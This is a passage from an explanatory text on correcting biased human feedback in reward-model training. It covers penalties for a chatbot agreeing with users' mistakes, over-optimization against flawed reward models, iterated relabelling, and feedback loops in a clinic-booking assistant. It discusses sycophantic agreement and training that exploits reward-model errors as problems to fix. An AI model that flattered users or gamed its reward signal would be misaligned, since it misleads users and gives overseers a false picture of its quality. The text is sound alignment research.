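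Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a mistake, just large enough to stop such agreement from increasing. They prove that this changes the trained chatbot as little as possible, but they have not tested this minimal version. The method also needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, because training could exploit the detector's mistakes. Training could exploit the new reward model's mistakes too, so a correction should not be judged only by how well that model predicts held-out labels. *CriticHack* (2026) cites work showing that a low prediction error does not guarantee good results after optimization, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models whose advantage on validation tasks often reversed during training.

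Limiting how far training can change the chatbot gives some protection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how that limit should depend on the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the trained model may depart from the original, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The limit K should therefore grow in line with log M, because further optimization risks exploiting errors in the reward model. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons (R² of 97% to 99%). It also implies that data have diminishing returns, since increasing M from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the achievable improvement by only about 11%.

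These experiments used a large reward model in place of human raters, and any errors in the labels were random. A constraint that affects every batch of labels causes systematic errors instead. A developer who applied the formula to uncorrected bookings would allow more optimization as the log grew, even though the extra bookings repeated the same error. The uncertainty left after a bias analysis would be a better guide to how much optimization is safe, but nobody has worked out a formula that uses it.

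Collecting new labels during training also helps with random errors. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeatedly gathered labels on a model's latest answers, refitted the reward model and trained again. Over-optimization shrank but remained after four rounds. Refitting on the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest. Here too a larger reward model supplied the labels, so they did not contain the persistent errors that constrained raters would introduce.

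Error rates may also change between rounds. If training makes flattery subtler, raters who once recognized it may start to miss it. A developer would need to validate a sample of answers from each round and use the error rates from that sample to correct that round's labels.

### Feedback from deployment

Once the assistant is in use, its recommendations influence the bookings it later learns from. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, says that user signals "directly reflect real user preferences" and so reduce the risk of exploiting a reward model's errors. Training on those signals increased watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. But watch time records behaviour, so this comparison cannot show whether users preferred what they watched.

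Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that it has influenced. In the simplest case, the new model's score is

new score = stable signal + b × old score

where the stable signal is the part of people's behaviour that does not depend on the model, and b is the strength of the model's influence. If b is between −1 and 1, repeated retraining settles at the stable signal divided by 1 − b. When the influence is stronger, a suitable penalty on large scores can still make the process settle.

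Hardt's example of a stable signal is the quality of a video, but the signal could also include the effect of a long journey. Suppose the journey gives the clinic a stable score of −0.2 relative to remote consultations, and b is 0.5. Starting from zero, successive models would give the clinic −0.2, −0.3 and −0.35, approaching −0.4, so retraining would exaggerate the effect of the constraint. Hardt also shows how to recover the stable signal from three successive models. Here, the scores 0, −0.2 and −0.3 change by −0.2 and then by −0.1. The ratio of these changes gives b as 0.5, and the stable signal is −0.3 − 0.5 × (−0.2), or −0.2. This removes the assistant's influence but leaves the effect of the journey, which needs a separate correction. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed between rounds.

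People's preferences may change too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a loop in which a system's outputs change users' preferences, which then determine which outputs the developer uses for retraining. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes feedback loops in which a system samples some populations less and less until none of their members remain in the data. For example, distant patients who gave up on the booking service would leave no records to relabel.

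A health service could limit these effects by showing a small random share of patients the two appointments in random order. Comparing their bookings with everyone else's would show how much the assistant's recommendations affect what patients book. The service could also repeat the taxi trial regularly and include people who had stopped booking.

### When plausible rates lead to opposite policies

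Suppose three draws of the distant patients' sensitivity are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.65. The corrected clinic shares are then 77%, 60% and 45%, so the first two reward models score the clinic higher and the third scores remote consultations higher. Averaging the three would hide this difference in ranking.

Wolf and colleagues tried a cautious alternative, worst-case optimization, which scores each answer by the lowest reward that any of several reward models gives it. Reward models refitted on the same uncorrected log would probably share its error, whereas models based on different sensitivities would differ in how they account for the constraint. But comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards, so the result depends on which option the developer sets to zero. With remote consultations at zero, the clinic's lowest score is −0.20, so remote consultations rank higher; with the clinic at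 zero, the lowest score for remote consultations is −1.22, so the clinic ranks higher.

Comparing the possible losses avoids this problem. Choosing the clinic would lose at most 0.20, which would happen if the third model is right, while choosing remote would lose up to 1.22 if the first is right. This favours the clinic, although reward gaps measure how often people choose an option and may not measure how much a wrong choice would harm them.

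More data can settle the question if they come from a validation sample rather than from the log. Offering taxis to a random sample of 200 distant patients would give an estimate of the share who prefer the clinic, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 60% from an even split.

The assistant can ask an individual patient directly. If the service can arrange transport, the assistant could say so and ask which appointment the patient would prefer. To avoid bothering everyone, it could ask only when the reward models disagree. A chatbot could likewise ask whether a user wants frank criticism or encouragement. The answer would apply to that person without any estimate of the group's error rates, although social pressure could still affect it.

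If neither is possible, the service can postpone the decision and do something easy to reverse in the meantime, such as listing both appointments in varying order without recommending either. Waiting has drawbacks, since patients who cannot travel still miss the clinic while the service collects evidence. But the service should require stronger evidence for closing an outreach clinic than for changing the order on a screen, because a closed clinic may be hard to reopen and the order is easy to change back.
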